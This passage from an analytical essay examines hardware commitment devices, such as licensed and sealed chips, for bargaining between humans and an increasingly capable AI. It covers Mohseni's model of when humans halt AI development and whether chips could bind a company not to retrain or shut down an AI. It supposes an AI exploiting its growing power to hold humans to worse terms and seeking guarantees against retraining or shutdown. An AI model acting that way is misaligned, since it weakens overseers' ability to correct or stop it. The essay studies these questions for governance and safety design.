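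Giving more governments the power to license the AI's chips would not necessarily spread the benefit. If any one of seven governments could license them, the AI would go to whichever asked for least, and by Mohseni's result none would gain from the deal. If five of the seven had to agree, some of this weakness would remain, because the AI could replace a government that asked too much with another. If all seven had to agree, none could undercut the others, but any one of them could cut off the chips that everyone else relied on.

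### Why the date matters

Humans would get the most from a hardware limit by fixing its terms while they could still stop the AI from becoming more capable. Mohseni shows why in a model with two periods. After the first period, humans can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI, in which case both sides keep what they have. If humans let it continue, the two sides bargain again with the AI in a stronger position.

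Suppose humans and the AI each have 50 units now (the figures are invented). A more capable AI would raise the total to 500 but could then hold humans to 20. Humans who foresee this will halt AI development, and both sides will stay at 50. If a device could bind the AI in advance to leave humans 60, humans would let development continue and the AI would get 440. If humans let development continue first and built the device afterwards, the AI would agree to leave them no more than the 20 it could already hold them to, and the device would make that split permanent.

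Mohseni also computed how often humans would halt when a binding promise would have left both sides better off. For an AI that cared nothing for humans, this happened in 65 per cent of the later conditions he tried. For an AI at 0.8 on his scale, it happened in 86 per cent, because such an AI gives humans better terms in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. It disappeared only at 0.998 and above. These are percentages of the cases he chose to compute, not estimates of how likely humans are to face one.

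*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that work on infrastructure for distant abilities could wait. It discusses commitment devices that would enforce agreements between AI agents, such as agents working for different companies. These devices are most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements. Waiting is sensible for ordinary commerce, where a late start does little harm. In Mohseni's model, however, humans will get worse terms if they wait until an AI negotiates well. Petrie and colleagues also think the engineering may have to begin several years before anyone needs the result.

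Like an early guardian, a device built early would need updates to keep up with the AI, but whoever signed the updates could also change the rules it enforces. David Dalrymple, who first proposed flexible hardware guarantees, wanted each set of rules to restrict the rules that could replace it. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. Engineers would need a formal language exact enough to define a concept such as a "back door", and a permanent layer of firmware that was nearly perfect from the start. They also say that the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to accept limits on themselves.

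The chips also could not transfer the 60 in the example, because they can cap or cut off computation but cannot move land, energy or income. Humans would have to make licences conditional on the AI handing over the 60, and somebody would have to judge whether it had done so.

### Whether the chips could bind humans too

An AI that accepted such a limit would want some assurance that humans would keep their side, and the same hardware could provide part of it. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner places rules on its own chips that it cannot remove for a set period and that other parties can verify. They also suggest that one state could give another irrevocable private use of an AI model on sealed chips. They have states in mind, but a company could use similar functions to promise an AI a fixed amount of computing for its own purposes until, say, the end of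 2028, and to promise not to retrain it during that time. If the only copy of the model were encrypted on sealed chips, the company would find it hard to alter the model secretly, because opening the enclosure would erase the keys.

A promise to keep the AI running would be harder to enforce. A chip can stop a computation on its own, but it cannot continue one without electricity, cooling and a building, all of which humans would control at first. A company that wanted to break its promise could switch off the power. The hardware would therefore constrain the AI more than it constrained humans, until the AI controlled its own power supply. Placing the chips in several rival countries would make a shutdown harder to arrange, unless all their governments became afraid of the AI at once.

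The AI would also need to know that the commitment was real. A chip could send it a signed statement of the rules in force, but the AI would have to check the signature against a key it had probably learned from the company that trained it, so the company could present a forgery, as in Nardo's scheme. Outside experts could examine the published design and inspect the chips, and the AI could rely on them if it had a way to reach them that the company didn't control.

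Humans would also give something up, because they could not punish the AI by withholding computing they had guaranteed to it. In the starting case of the earlier deterrence example, the chance of punishment had to be at least 20 per cent. If guaranteed computing improved the punished outcome from minus 100 to minus 20, that minimum would rise to 33 per cent. But if the AI had doubted human promises, the guarantee might raise the value it placed on compliance from 60 to 80, and the minimum would then fall to 17 per cent.
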